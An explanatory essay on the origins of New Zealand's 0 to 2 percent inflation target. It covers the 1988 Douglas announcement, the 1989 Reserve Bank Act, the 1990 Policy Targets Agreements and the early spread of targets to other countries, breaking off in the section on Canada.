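# How New Zealand's 1989 two percent inflation target became a global anchor

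## Inflation, central banks and numerical targets before 1988

An inflation target is a publicly announced number or range for the yearly rise in consumer prices that a central bank commits, or is ordered, to achieve. A central bank issues a country's money and steers its short-term interest rates. In most rich countries the target is now 2 percent. The popular account that New Zealand set this target in 1989 is wrong about both the date and the figure. Roger Douglas, the finance minister, announced a goal of 0 to 1 percent inflation in a television interview on 1 April 1988. Parliament passed the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act, which gave the central bank its independence, in December 1989. The first Policy Targets Agreement, a public contract between the minister and the bank's governor, dates from March 1990 (Sherwin 2000, *Strategic Choices in Inflation Targeting*). It set a target band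 of 0 to 2 percent, so 2 percent was the ceiling and 1 percent the midpoint.

It is often claimed that the 2 percent figure was arbitrary, that it came from New Zealand, and that changing it would now cost too much, whatever its merits. On the first claim, *How one Kiwi tamed inflation* (Works in Progress, 2025) traces inflation targeting to "an offhand comment and a political gamble". Any of these claims might be true of the practice of announcing a target but false of the 2 percent figure, or the other way round.

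### Prices, interest rates and expectations

Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise. Statistical offices measure it with a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services similar to what households buy. If the basket cost $100 a year ago and costs $105 today, inflation is 5 percent. The index tends to overstate the true rise in the cost of living, because shoppers switch to cheaper goods when one price jumps while the basket changes only occasionally, and because part of a higher price may pay for a better product. This overstatement, called measurement bias, matters a good deal for a target close to zero. When New Zealand chose its band, Sherwin writes, there was "a loose presumption" that the bias might be about 1 percentage point. If so, measured inflation of 1 percent meant a stable cost of living.

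Central banks today act on inflation mainly through a policy rate, the short-term interest rate that they set for commercial banks and other interest rates tend to follow. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less and sellers find it harder to raise prices. These effects take time, and by the late 1990s New Zealand's Reserve Bank was aiming policy at inflation six to eight quarters ahead. In the 1980s it had no official interest rate and instead influenced the quantity of cash that banks held for settling payments. It moved to a policy rate only in 1999, as Murray Sherwin, then a deputy governor, explained that year in a speech, *Mr Sherwin discusses the origins of New Zealand's inflation targeting regime* (1999).

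The interest rate written into a loan is a nominal rate. The real rate is what the borrower expects to give up in purchasing power, and the two differ by expected inflation:

nominal rate = real rate + expected inflation

A loan at 7 percent has a real interest rate of 2 percent if people expect inflation of 5 percent, and 6 percent if they expect inflation of 1 percent. Very low inflation can make it harder for a central bank to reduce real rates, because there is a level near zero, called the lower bound, below which it cannot usefully cut its policy rate. With the policy rate at zero, the real rate is minus 2 percent if people expect 2 percent inflation, but zero if they expect none.

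Inflation expectations are what households, firms and investors think inflation will be. They matter because they are partly self-fulfilling. If a union and an employer are settling wages for the year and both expect prices to rise by 6 percent, the workers need a 6 percent raise to maintain their purchasing power. The employer can afford it because it expects to charge 6 percent more for its own products. When other firms strike the same bargain, costs rise by 6 percent across the economy, and firms pass them on. Had everyone expected 2 percent, wage rises of 2 percent would have left both sides where they were in real terms, with much lower inflation.

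A central bank can break this loop by keeping interest rates high. Employers who have granted 6 percent raises then find that their customers will not pay 6 percent more, and they lay people off. So more people lose their jobs when a central bank brings inflation down without the public believing that it will fall. Economists use "credibility" to mean the degree to which people believe that a central bank will do what it has announced. They call expectations "anchored" when these stay near the target even while current inflation does not.

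Sherwin describes New Zealand's inflation in the early 1980s as "institutionalized": contracts linked wages and prices to past inflation, firms set prices at cost plus a margin, and the exchange rate fell in small steps. Annual inflation had been around 10 to 15 percent since the early 1970s, according to *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (McDermott and Williams, 2018), an account from inside the Reserve Bank.

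### Why a promise of low inflation is hard to keep

If expectations matter so much, a government might try to lower inflation by announcing a low rate, but it has a reason to break that promise once people have adjusted to it. Suppose the union and the employer believe a promise of 2 percent inflation and settle on a 2 percent raise. If the government then loosens policy and lets prices rise by 5 percent, wages fall by about 3 percent in real terms, so hiring is cheaper and unemployment drops for a while. The policy that was best before the wage bargain is no longer best after it, a problem that economists call time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set it out in 1977 and later shared a Nobel prize. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) stresses that the problem can arise even when policymakers want just what the public wants.

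Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the temptation into a formula. Write π for actual inflation and πᵉ for the inflation that people expected when they made their plans. The cost to society in one period is

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where a and b are positive. The first term is the harm done by inflation, which grows ever faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation. It includes extra jobs, and also a saving for the treasury, because unexpected inflation shrinks the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon reckoned that with about $1 trillion of American public debt in 1981, each extra 1 percent of surprise inflation was worth some $10 billion.

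Once wages are settled, πᵉ is a given. A policymaker who wants z as low as possible raises inflation until a little more would do as much harm as good, which happens at π = b/a. Workers and employers can do the same sum, however. They expect b/a from the start, the surprise vanishes, and the country has the inflation without the jobs. With a = 1 and b = 4, and inflation in percent, the possible outcomes look like this:

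| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policymaker breaks a promise of zero that people believed | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| The policymaker keeps a binding promise of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| There is no binding promise, and people know it | 4 | 4 | 8 |

People have no reason to believe the promise, because breaking it gives the best result. The realistic choice is between the lower two rows, and of these, a commitment gives the better result.

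A law can supply the commitment, and so, up to a point, can reputation. In Barro and Gordon's version, a broken promise leads people to expect the bad outcome for one period, after which trust returns. A government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 8 now and loses 8 later. Because later losses count for less, it would break that promise, but it would keep a slightly looser one. If the government gives the next period nine-tenths the weight of the present one, the lowest inflation that the threat of lost trust can sustain is about 0.2 percent. If it gives the next period only half the weight, the lowest is about 1.3 percent.

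Barro and Gordon's model supports binding the policymaker to low inflation, but it doesn't single out 2 percent and leaves the exact figure to other considerations. The ideal rule in the model is zero inflation because the formula assumes that inflation does the least harm at zero. Barro and Gordon admitted that economists "have not presented very convincing arguments" for why inflation is so harmful.

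A central bank that understands the time-inconsistency problem can simply decline to create surprise inflation. Mishkin (2001), in *Inflation Targeting*, traces the problem to political pressure on the bank, which fits New Zealand well. Under a 1973 amendment to its governing law, the Reserve Bank's job was to "give effect to the monetary policy of the Government". The government dropped the anti-inflation measures of 1976 and 1977 once they began to hurt, and before the 1981 election, according to Works in Progress, the prime minister, Robert Muldoon, ignored repeated advice to tighten policy. According to McDermott and Williams, this experience and the writing on time inconsistency both strongly influenced the 1989 Act.

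### Exchange rates and money growth

Governments looked for commitments of this kind long before anyone spoke of inflation targeting. Each needed a nominal anchor, a publicly known quantity that constrains people's expectations of future prices.

The exchange rate is the oldest of these anchors. A country fixes the value of its currency in gold, or in the currency of a larger country with low inflation, and over time its inflation drifts toward that of its partner. The rule is simple and anyone can check it daily. But the country gives up most of its power to set interest rates for its own conditions, and it has to defend the rate when traders bet against it. New Zealand let its dollar float in March 1985 and did not intervene in the market afterwards, so by 1988 it no longer had this anchor.

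Money growth was the main alternative. By definition, the stock of money multiplied by its velocity, the number of times a year that each dollar changes hands, equals total spending. If velocity is steady and the economy's output grows by 3 percent, money growth of 5 percent implies about 2 percent inflation. The approach therefore depended on velocity being predictable. A central bank has more direct control over money than over prices, and money figures are available sooner. By the early 1980s most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies, were announcing a target for money or credit.

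In the United States, money growth stopped being a reliable guide to inflation in the 1980s. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, announced in October 1979 that it would concentrate on slowing the growth of money. Growth in M1, a narrow measure made up mostly of cash and checking accounts, fell from 7.9 percent in 1979 to 5.1 percent in 1981. A severe recession followed, and in October 1982 the chairman, Paul Volcker, acknowledged that the M1 target no longer applied. Benjamin Friedman's *Lessons on Monetary Policy from the 1980s* (1988) describes what happened next. Over the five years to mid-1987, M1 grew by an average of 10.8 percent a year, the fastest sustained pace since the Second World War. Prominent economists warned repeatedly that inflation would return, but it fell and stayed low. Until 1980 the ratio of M1 to national income had declined by roughly 3 percent a year.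 If that trend had continued, the ratio would have been 0.10 by the spring of 1987, but it was 0.17. Commentators explained this by a fall in velocity. Friedman compared that to saying that "the sun rose because it was morning", since velocity is the same ratio turned upside down.

Tight policy had brought American inflation down, but M1 had failed as a guide to how tight policy was. Bernanke (2006), in *Monetary aggregates and monetary policy at the Federal Reserve*, a speech he gave as the Fed's chairman, blamed deregulation and financial innovation. Banks had introduced new kinds of account, which made it hard to forecast how much M1 people wanted to hold. He also mentioned what he called the Goodhart-Lucas law, that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers exploit it, but he doubted that it explained much in the American case, because the Fed had seldom relied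 heavily on the money supply to guide policy.

Britain mostly missed its money targets. Needham reports in *The 1981 Budget* that broad money, which includes savings deposits, grew by 25 percent in 1973/74 against a limit of 15 percent, and by 16 percent in 1977/78 against a range of 9 to 13 percent. In March 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government published falling target ranges for money growth over four years. A year later money growth was well above target and inflation was 12.6 percent, higher than when the government took office. Officials at the Bank of England had doubted the plan from the start, because the link between broad money and inflation had broken down during the 1970s. Works in Progress quotes Gerald Bouey, governor of Canada's central bank, as saying, "We didn't abandon monetary aggregates, they abandoned us." Canada had largely hit its money targets between 1975 and 1982,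 but inflation still averaged 8 percent.

New Zealand's officials looked in their own data for a stable link between money and prices but, Sherwin recalled, did not find one. An inflation target does not need such a link. The central bank may use any information it likes, and the public judges it on inflation, which is what people care about. But inflation responds to policy slowly and never precisely, so the bank may miss its target because of bad luck as easily as bad policy.

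Publishing a numerical target for inflation was not entirely new either. McDermott and Williams note that Italy, Greece and Portugal all announced single-year inflation targets at times in the early 1980s, that Sweden briefly targeted the price level in the 1930s, and that West Germany's policy closely resembled inflation targeting, although it officially targeted money. In their view, none of these was a complete and lasting system like those that came later. The claim that the idea came from New Zealand must therefore refer to the complete system or to the two percent figure, and the evidence for each is different.

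### Baselines, targets and the word "arbitrary"

Policymakers can easily turn a descriptive baseline, a figure for how things were at some past date, into a normative target, a figure for how things ought to be. In November 1967, while seeking a loan from the International Monetary Fund, the British government told banks to freeze their total lending at its mid-November level. That was the amount the banks happened to have lent by then, and nobody had judged it to be the right one. Needham points out that ceilings of this sort favoured established customers over newer businesses. Forecasts can also become targets. In 1972 the Bank of England estimated that broad money would have to grow by 20 percent to accommodate the government's budget, and officials made the estimate their unpublished target, but broad money grew by 27 percent.

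In 1988, New Zealand also had a baseline that the government could have adopted as an easy target, since inflation and inflation expectations seemed to be settling at around 5 to 7 percent. The band of 0 to 2 percent was instead a normative target, well below any rate the country had recently sustained.

Such a number can be arbitrary in at least three senses. There may be no reason for it, so that whoever chose 2 would have been as content with 7. Or there may be a good reason to want low inflation but none for the exact figure. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, defined price stability as inflation low enough that households and businesses need not take it into account in everyday decisions. Mishkin thought that any number between zero and 3 percent would meet that test, which is a reason to reject 10 percent but not to prefer 2 over 1.5. Finally, the reason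 may come after the number. According to Works in Progress, most of the research on why inflation targeting works came after countries had adopted it. Later research can provide a good reason to keep a number, but it can't explain why anyone picked it.

The claim about cost rests on entrenchment, the process by which a number becomes costly to change because people, contracts and institutions have adjusted to it. Someone who lends money for thirty years at a fixed 5 percent, assuming 2 percent inflation, expects a real return of 3 percent. If the target moves to 4 percent and inflation follows, the real return drops to 1 percent and the borrower gains the difference. Wage agreements, pensions and government bonds also depend on expected inflation. The cost exists even if the original figure was poorly chosen, and it can grow with every contract that relies on it. Money targets never became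 entrenched. The Federal Reserve changed its M1 range in the middle of 1983 and again in 1985, suspended it in 1986 and set none in 1987, and few households had a wage or a mortgage that depended on it.

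## New Zealand, 1988 to 1992: from a television remark to a legal target

In early 1988 New Zealand had neither a fixed exchange rate nor a money target, and its officials described their aim for inflation only loosely, as "low single figure inflation" or as something close to the rate in trading partners. The pressure for a specific number came from the finance minister, and few people at the Reserve Bank were pressing for anything more exact. Silverstone (2014), in *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*, describes a survey he helped to run at the Bank in March 1987, while on study leave from a university. Some 25 of the Bank's economists were asked whether it should have an explicit path for inflation. Twelve answered, seven in favour and five against, and those in favour did not necessarily want the path made public. In June 1987 the Bank wrote in a guide for laymen that policymakers generally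 had no specific figure in mind, at least in the short term.

### The interview of 1 April 1988

Roger Douglas had been finance minister since July 1984, in a Labour government that removed price and wage controls, cut tariffs, sold state businesses and floated the currency. The government also told the Reserve Bank to reduce inflation and let it make the daily decisions, although the law still gave them to the minister. Early results were poor. The worst figure, given by Don Brash, governor of the Bank from 1988 to 2002, in *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation* (2013), was a price rise of 18.9 percent in the year to June 1987. Much of that was a one-time increase caused by the 10 percent goods and services tax (GST) introduced in late 1986. In a 2002 speech, *Inflation targeting 14 years on*, Brash put the tax's effect on the consumer price index at about 8 percent, which means inflation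 that year would have been about 11 percent without it.

Inflation was 9 percent in the year to March 1988, by which time the tax had dropped out of the comparison. The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed the official figure when it came out, in Brendon Burns's report *Inflation not low enough* of 15 April 1988, which also gave the December figure of 9.6 percent. Haworth, Kostanyan and Laxton (2019), however, write in *Transparent Monetary Policy* that the Reserve Bank brought inflation down from 19 percent in 1988 to 2 percent by 1991. Their starting point looks like the mid-1987 peak, dated a year too late. Correcting it reduces the fall in inflation after the announcement from 17 percentage points to about 7, which matters for any judgment of the target.

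Inflation had fallen to 9 percent, its first time in single figures in fifteen years apart from a brief period under a price freeze. Businesses expected it to average 6.7 percent over the next two years, according to Works in Progress. Douglas worried that people would think this was good enough and assume that the Bank would relax and accept 5 to 7 percent. According to Burns, Douglas said there seemed to be a "psychological barrier" at this level. Douglas said that stopping there would be a disaster because inflation in other Western countries was half as high and falling.

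In late March Douglas told his advisers that the government needed to convey its commitment to lower inflation. According to Works in Progress, they left the meeting unsure how seriously to take him. The next day he said on television that the government wanted inflation of "around 0 or 0 to 1 percent" within about two years. Sherwin recalled in his 1999 speech that Douglas had consulted neither officials nor, apparently, his parliamentary colleagues, and that the remark surprised the Reserve Bank as much as anyone. The two accounts are compatible if Douglas discussed the need for a signal with his advisers but did not tell them the figure.

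The remark was meant to change expectations so that fewer jobs would be lost in lowering inflation. At first there was little sign that it worked. The Bank had forecast that inflation would fall below 4 percent within two years, and a newspaper cartoon that April mocked the idea. Eight months later a survey of business opinion found that firms expected inflation of 6.3 percent for the year ahead, compared with an actual rate of 5.6 percent. Brash, by then governor, complained about the gap in the Press's *Intervention denied* (1988). Douglas was not always so ambitious in public. In July 1988, as the Press reported in *'Govt committed to reducing inflation'*, he told people to base their pricing and wage decisions on quarterly price rises of less than 1 percent, which could add up to almost 4 percent a year.

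### How 0 to 1 became 0 to 2

After the interview, Douglas became less definite about the timetable, but he asked the Reserve Bank and the Treasury to work out public inflation goals that would support what he had said. Within weeks the goal was 0 to 2 percent.

Officials changed the figure to allow for measurement bias in the consumer price index. The news site Quartz puts their estimate at about 0.75 percentage points, which they rounded up to 1. According to Works in Progress, the Bank then added 1 point to the top of Douglas's range. It left the bottom at zero. Yet an index that overstates inflation does so at every level, so the same correction would have moved the bottom of the range to 1. The effect is easiest to see by subtracting the bias from each possible range:

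| Range for measured inflation | True inflation if the bias is 1 point | True inflation if the bias is 0.75 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (Douglas's remark) | −1 to 0 | −0.75 to 0.25 |
| 1 to 2 (both ends corrected) | 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 1.25 |
| 0 to 2 (the band that officials chose) | −1 to 1 | −0.75 to 1.25 |

The index's bias alone does not explain how Douglas's range of 0 to 1 percent became 0 to 2 percent. If he meant that the true cost of living should rise by 0 to 1 percent a year, the equivalent range on the index was 1 to 2 percent. If he meant the index itself, his range needed no correction, and its upper end already meant a stable cost of living.

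In 2013 Brash gave a tidier explanation. He said the band was centred on 1 percent, which meant true price stability once the upward bias in measured inflation was removed, and allowed 1 point on either side because monetary policy is imprecise. This explains why the band started at zero, but he offers no calculation for the 1-point margin. He also became governor only on 1 September 1988, when by his own account everyone already understood that the task was to get inflation between zero and 2 percent. He may therefore be describing how the Bank came to understand the band rather than how officials arrived at it in April and May. In a 2017 article, *Inflation targeting three decades on*, he introduced the same explanation with "To the extent we had a rationale" and supported the 1-point bias with the finding of the Boskin committee in the United States. New Zealand's officials can't have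 relied on that finding, because the committee reported in 1996.

The participants also disagree about what Douglas said and who chose the band. Douglas told Reuters, "I just announced it was gonna be 2%, and it sort of stuck" (Japan Times, 2023). Brash gave another version in *Inflation targeting in New Zealand, 1988 to 2000*, a speech to a business audience in Melbourne.

| Account | Douglas's figure in April 1988 | Where the band of 0 to 2 came from |
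|---|---|---|
| Sherwin, 1999 | Around 0, or 0 to 1 percent | Advice from officials over the following weeks |
| Brash, 2000 | 0 to 2 percent | Douglas's instruction to the Bank |
| Brash, 2013 | Around 0, or 0 to 1 percent | An understanding in place by September 1988 |
| Douglas, 2023 | 2 percent | His own announcement |
| Works in Progress, 2025 | Around 0, or 0 to 1 percent | The Bank's addition of 1 point to the top |

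The lower figure is more likely to be correct. Sherwin and Brash's later account give it in nearly identical words, and *Legislating for independence*, an article in Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia, also reports that Douglas called for no more than 1 percent. These accounts may share a source, so they should not be treated as independent evidence. But someone who had lived with a target of 0 to 2 percent for years could easily come to remember it as the original figure, and there is little apparent reason for anyone to invent a different one.

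The best evidence on who chose the band comes from Michael Reddell, who ran the Reserve Bank's monetary policy unit. He told Works in Progress that it was settled "more by osmosis than by ministerial sign-off", and he told Quartz that the process "wasn't ruthlessly scientific". His account fits Sherwin's version better than Brash's story of an instruction. David Archer, later an assistant governor, described inflation targets as "the least bad of the alternatives available". He was explaining why the Bank chose to target inflation at all, after money growth had proved useless as a guide, though his comment is sometimes set beside Reddell's as if it also concerned the number.

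The target became firmer during 1989. In May, Brash said in a Press article headed *'Outlook brighter'* that the Bank was serious about inflation of 0 to 2 percent. Two days later Douglas, who had by then left the finance ministry, was still talking about getting inflation down to between zero and 3 percent when he spoke to property valuers, according to the Press's *Douglas confident on interest rates*. His successor, David Caygill, included 0 to 2 percent among the economic goals of the 1989 Budget, and the Bank set it out as a strict target in its annual report.

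The deadline had an even less scientific origin. While preparing that report, Brash wrote that he was confident of getting inflation below 2 percent by the year to March 1993. Caygill asked whether the end of 1992 might be feasible, because he liked the sound of "0 to 2 by '92". Brash and his colleagues then repeated the slogan to Rotary clubs, farmers' groups, churches and schools.

When industry leaders asked Caygill that October to relax the range so that an economic recovery could gather pace, he refused, but said, "There is nothing magic about the zero to 2 per cent range." *No trigger for bank in poll* (Smellie, 1989) reports his two reasons for keeping it. He doubted that 3 percent would produce anything dramatically different from 2 percent, so the country had little to gain by moving. He also said the range would give New Zealand lower inflation than its four main trading partners.

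The number was arbitrary only in the sense that there was a good reason for wanting very low inflation but a rough one for the exact range. Douglas chose it to rule out 5 to 7 percent. Within a year or so he had spoken of 0 to 1 and of 0 to 3, and Caygill saw little difference between 2 and 3. Officials thought a ceiling of 1 percent too low because of measurement bias. They already had this reason when they set the band, but it depended on a rounded estimate that they applied to one end of the range. Two percent was the most inflation the Bank was supposed to allow, and no one in these accounts argued that it was the best rate.

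### The Reserve Bank Act of 1989

The law that gave the target legal force began as a separate project in mid-1986, when Douglas asked officials how to make it harder for politicians to manipulate monetary policy for short-term ends. He wanted protection against future governments, including ones led by his own party. Officials recommended some independence for the Reserve Bank, but Sherwin stresses that an inflation target was not part of the original idea.

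The target entered the law through a wider reform of public management. New Zealand was reorganizing its government departments on a contract model, in which a minister specifies what an agency must deliver, the manager decides how to deliver it, and the minister judges the manager on the result. The reformers distinguished outputs from outcomes. Outputs are the products or services an agency controls, such as safety inspections, while outcomes are the wider effects the government wants, such as fewer accidents. The reformers normally held managers accountable for outputs, because many things besides a manager's work affect outcomes.

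This was difficult to apply to a central bank. Some officials proposed treating the monetary base, the cash and bank reserves that the central bank itself supplies, as the Reserve Bank's output. But without a stable link between money and prices, such a contract made little sense. Officials decided instead to hold the Bank accountable for inflation itself and for the judgments it made in pursuing its goal, which the governor's employment contract would state. At that stage nobody expected the contract to attract more attention than those of other public-sector chief executives, which attracted little. When Douglas's interview led to a public inflation goal, the contract became the natural place for it. In *Institutional frameworks for inflation targeting* (2000), a speech given in Bangkok, Sherwin said that the system owed far more to the Harvard Business School than to the monetarists of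 Chicago.

Haworth and colleagues describe the result differently, as essentially a solution to the problem in Barro and Gordon's model, where a government that promises low inflation is tempted to break its word. Both descriptions are partly true. Works in Progress reports that the Bank, drawing on research about time inconsistency, wanted the law to require price stability and make the Bank's own board responsible for delivering it. The Treasury objected that unelected officials needed political oversight. Under the compromise, the elected government took part in choosing the goal and the governor alone chose the means. Economists call this control over the means instrument independence. The American and German central banks had more freedom, since they could also decide what their goals meant in practice.

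Under section 8 of the Act, the Bank's primary function was to achieve and maintain "stability in the general level of prices". The previous law had also listed production, trade and full employment. The Act contained no numerical target. Section 9 required the minister and any new governor to agree on policy targets for the governor's term. Sherwin points out that they could have chosen a target for money growth or total national income, provided it was consistent with stable prices. But Brash recalled that everyone knew they would use the inflation range announced more than eighteen months earlier. The minister had to publish the agreement. A government could set a different goal for up to a year at a time, but only by a public order that Parliament could debate, and none has ever done so.

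The governor also had to publish a statement at least every six months explaining what the Bank had done and what it intended to do. A board of directors monitored his performance and could recommend his dismissal if it was inadequate. In early 1989 Brash asked why the agreement was to be with him personally rather than with the Bank. He was told that a minister could not realistically dismiss the whole Bank or even the whole board, but "we sure as hell can fire the governor!" This gave the goal a credibility that earlier promises had lacked, because the governor could now lose his job if he gave in to pressure for easier policy.

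Parliament passed the Act without a dissenting vote, although agreement was narrower than the vote implied. Sherwin recalls that both main parties had struggled to support it, and that Robert Muldoon, a former prime minister who would certainly have opposed it, was in hospital at the time. Ten of the 23 submissions to the parliamentary committee raised concerns about giving the Bank a single objective. Most of these submitters did not dispute the value of low inflation but wanted a reference to jobs or output as well. The committee rejected this, reasoning that monetary policy can ultimately achieve only one thing.

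### The two agreements of 1990

Caygill and Brash signed the first Policy Targets Agreement on 2 March 1990. Under the agreement, annual inflation of 0 to 2 percent "will be taken to represent the achievement of price ...". The text, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990), includes no argument for that range. The Bank was to reach it by the year ending December 1992 and keep inflation there until Brash's term ended in August 1993.

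Holding the governor responsible for inflation raised the problem that the contract model had tried to avoid, because much of what moves consumer prices is outside a central bank's control. New Zealand's consumer price index included house prices and mortgage costs, so raising interest rates to lower inflation would first push measured inflation up. The government had also raised GST from 10 to 12.5 percent in July 1989. If sellers passed on the full increase, the price of a taxed item rose by about 2.3 percent (1.125 divided by 1.10), more than the whole width of the target band. The agreement therefore excluded the direct effect of the GST increase from the planned reduction in inflation.

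Caygill and Brash agreed to renegotiate the targets after certain future shocks. A change in GST would automatically lead to new targets if it affected inflation in 1992 or 1993, as would a change in other indirect taxes that moved the price level by at least half a percentage point in a year. A large change in export or import prices, a natural disaster or an outbreak of livestock disease could also lead to new targets. The aim was to allow the direct effect on prices once but prevent it from spreading into wages and other prices. If a new tax added 2 percentage points to inflation, for example, they might agree on a target of 2 to 4 percent for that year and return to 0 to 2 percent the next. They ruled out such relief for increases in wages or profit margins, so unions and firms could not expect the Bank to tolerate inflation that they had caused.

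The Bank had accepted this arrangement reluctantly, according to Works in Progress, and soon found it impractical. A target that the minister and the governor reopened after every shock would not do much to steady expectations. Labour's defeat in the election of late 1990 created a chance to replace it. On 19 December the new finance minister, Ruth Richardson, signed a second agreement with Brash, which appears in the Gazette's *Government Appointments and Policy Agreement* (1991). Under this agreement, the target stayed at 0 to 2 percent whatever happened. When a shock pushed inflation outside the band, the Bank had to publish an estimate of the direct effect and explain how it would keep that effect temporary. The governor remained fully accountable for his response. The agreement also added government charges and local authority levies to the list of shocks.

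Richardson and Brash also put the deadline back by a year, to December 1993. Many people then believed that the exchange rate had to fall to reduce a large deficit with the rest of the world, and a weaker currency would make imports more expensive and slow the fall in inflation. The new government was willing to change the date and the rules for exceptions, but it kept the number its opponents had chosen. Brash recalled in 2002 that, after the first year or two, his colleagues at the Bank spent little time debating the best rate of inflation, because "the target had been agreed". Reddell (1999), in *Origins and early development of the inflation target*, dates most of the structure still in use in 1999 to the end of 1990.

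### Falling inflation and rising unemployment

Inflation was below 2 percent by the end of 1991, a year ahead of the original deadline and two years ahead of the revised one. Many of Brash's colleagues had thought reaching 5 percent would be fairly easy but getting below 2 percent would be close to impossible.

They achieved it with very limited knowledge of how their policy worked. Brash admitted in 2002 that in the early years the Bank had no evidence on how far a change in interest rates would move inflation in New Zealand. It did estimate that a 1 percent rise in the currency's value lowered consumer prices by about 0.4 percent over the following year or so, mainly through cheaper imports. On that estimate, a 5 percent rise would move inflation from the top of the band to the bottom. The Bank therefore kept an unpublished "comfort zone" for the exchange rate, which it adjusted as its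 inflation forecasts changed. When the currency left the zone, officials usually needed only to say that conditions were out of line with the target. Traders then moved interest rates and the exchange rate, knowing that if they ignored the Bank, it could restrict the cash that banks used to settle payments.

The first political test of this independence came in mid-1990, when the Labour government announced an expansionary budget a few months before the election. Long-term interest rates rose, the currency fell, and the Bank tightened policy. Before the 1981 election, by contrast, Muldoon had ignored the Bank's warnings. In 1990 the opposition campaigned for lower interest rates, but it promised to achieve them through tighter budgets and labour-market reform rather than by pressuring the Bank.

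Unemployment rose as inflation fell, from 6.4 percent when Brash took office in 1988 to 11 percent three years later, when inflation reached the target. Interest rates on 90-day loans rose to 15 percent in 1990, according to Haworth and colleagues. Tight monetary policy was one cause of the job losses. Others were the 1987 share price crash, the removal of import controls and export subsidies, and job cuts at state businesses. The railways alone went from 21,000 employees to 5,000 during the reforms. Brash has said that he knows of no country that reduced inflation without some economic harm.

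Whether the target made that cost smaller is a separate matter, and it is what Douglas had hoped for in April 1988. Economists measure the cost with a sacrifice ratio:

sacrifice ratio = output lost, as a percentage of one year's output ÷ fall in inflation, in percentage points

The sacrifice ratio is the percentage of a year's output that a country gives up for each point it lowers inflation. A country that gives up 6 percent to lower inflation by 4 points has a ratio of 1.5. If a public target persuades people to expect lower inflation, the ratio should be smaller than in a similar country without one. The economist Guy Debelle compared New Zealand with Australia, which lowered its inflation in the same period but had no target until afterwards. Brash reported in 2002 that Debelle had found similar ratios in both countries.

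Brash did not put much weight on this. New Zealand's inflation had been worse than Australia's for some years, so New Zealanders probably had more reason to doubt that it would fall, and GST had twice pushed prices up while the Bank was trying to bring inflation down. Both would have made reducing inflation harder in New Zealand, so a similar ratio might conceal some benefit from the target. These objections are reasonable, but they only explain why a benefit might be hard to see, and a comparison of two countries with different histories can't show that there was one.

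The most direct evidence that the target affected behaviour comes from the unions. In October 1990 Ken Douglas, the head of the New Zealand Council of Trade Unions, argued in a newspaper article that the Bank's objective was far too narrow, but that as long as the Bank pursued it, unions would have to moderate their wage claims or see more people lose their jobs. He then campaigned for moderate settlements, with what Brash called considerable courage. Douglas disliked the policy but changed his demands because he believed the Bank would carry it out, as the theory of credibility predicts. This is only one case, however, and unemployment was by then high enough to restrain wages anyway.

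Bond markets provide weaker support. In the mid-1980s investors wanted about 10 percentage points more interest on New Zealand's long-term government bonds than on American ones. The gap was about 4 points by early 1990 and below 2 points for most of the following decade. Much of the narrowing had therefore happened before Caygill and Brash signed the first agreement, and Brash himself attributes most of it to lower inflation. In his 1999 speech Sherwin conceded that much of the world had also reduced inflation over the period, usually under less strict arrangements. New Zealand's record went from one of the worst among rich countries to about average, which suggests that the worldwide decline was not the only cause. But a stricter central bank could have produced that improvement even without a published number.

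Brash has no doubt that the 1989 framework worked, in that inflation came down and stayed low. He is more careful about whether it reduced the economic cost of disinflation, as Douglas had wanted. In 2002 he said he believed the target had helped to change expectations "at the margin" but could not prove it. In 2017 he wrote that it was impossible to know for certain whether the target had reduced the cost, because so many other policies were changing at the same time.

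## 1991 to 1999: how targets near 2 percent spread to other countries

Canada became the second country with an inflation target in February 1991, too early to be copying a success. New Zealand's inflation did not fall below 2 percent until the end of that year, and its unemployment was still rising. By January 1999 Britain, Sweden, Finland, Australia, Spain and the new euro area had also announced how much inflation they would accept. Their first numbers differed:

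| Country | Date | First number | Price index | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | February 1991 | 3 percent by the end of 1992, 2.5 by mid-1994, 2 by the end of 1995, each plus or minus 1 point | Consumer prices | Fear that a new sales tax and dearer oil would raise inflation expectations |
| Britain | October 1992 | 1 to 4 percent | Retail prices without mortgage interest | Loss of the exchange-rate peg |
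| Sweden | January 1993 | 2 percent, plus or minus 1 point | Consumer prices | Loss of the exchange-rate peg |
| Finland | February 1993 | 2 percent, with no band | Consumer prices without indirect taxes, subsidies and housing costs | Loss of the exchange-rate peg |
| Australia | 1993 | 2 to 3 percent on average over the medium term | "Underlying" consumer prices | No crisis; inflation had already fallen |
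| Euro area | October 1998 | Below 2 percent | Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices | Preparation for the single currency |

Most of these dates and indices come from a list in Sherwin's 1999 speech. He put Britain's target at 2.5 percent, but that was a later figure. He also listed Spain, which began targeting inflation in November 1994 and had a target of 2 percent by 1999.

Countries agreed that they should announce a numerical inflation target well before they agreed on the number. Almost all the targets included 2 percent, but in different ways. It was the ceiling in the euro area, as it had been in New Zealand, and the floor in Australia. Sweden made it a midpoint, and Finland made it a single-point target. In Britain it was one of the rates within a wide range.

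### Canada: a stop on the way down

Canada's dollar had floated since June 1970, so the country had no exchange-rate peg to lose. After giving up its money target in 1982, the Bank of Canada spent years looking for another anchor. *Credibility, Flexibility and Renewal* (Carter, Mendes and Schembri 2018) reports that the Bank considered broader measures of money and early versions of targets for total national spending and for the price level, but found none of them satisfactory.

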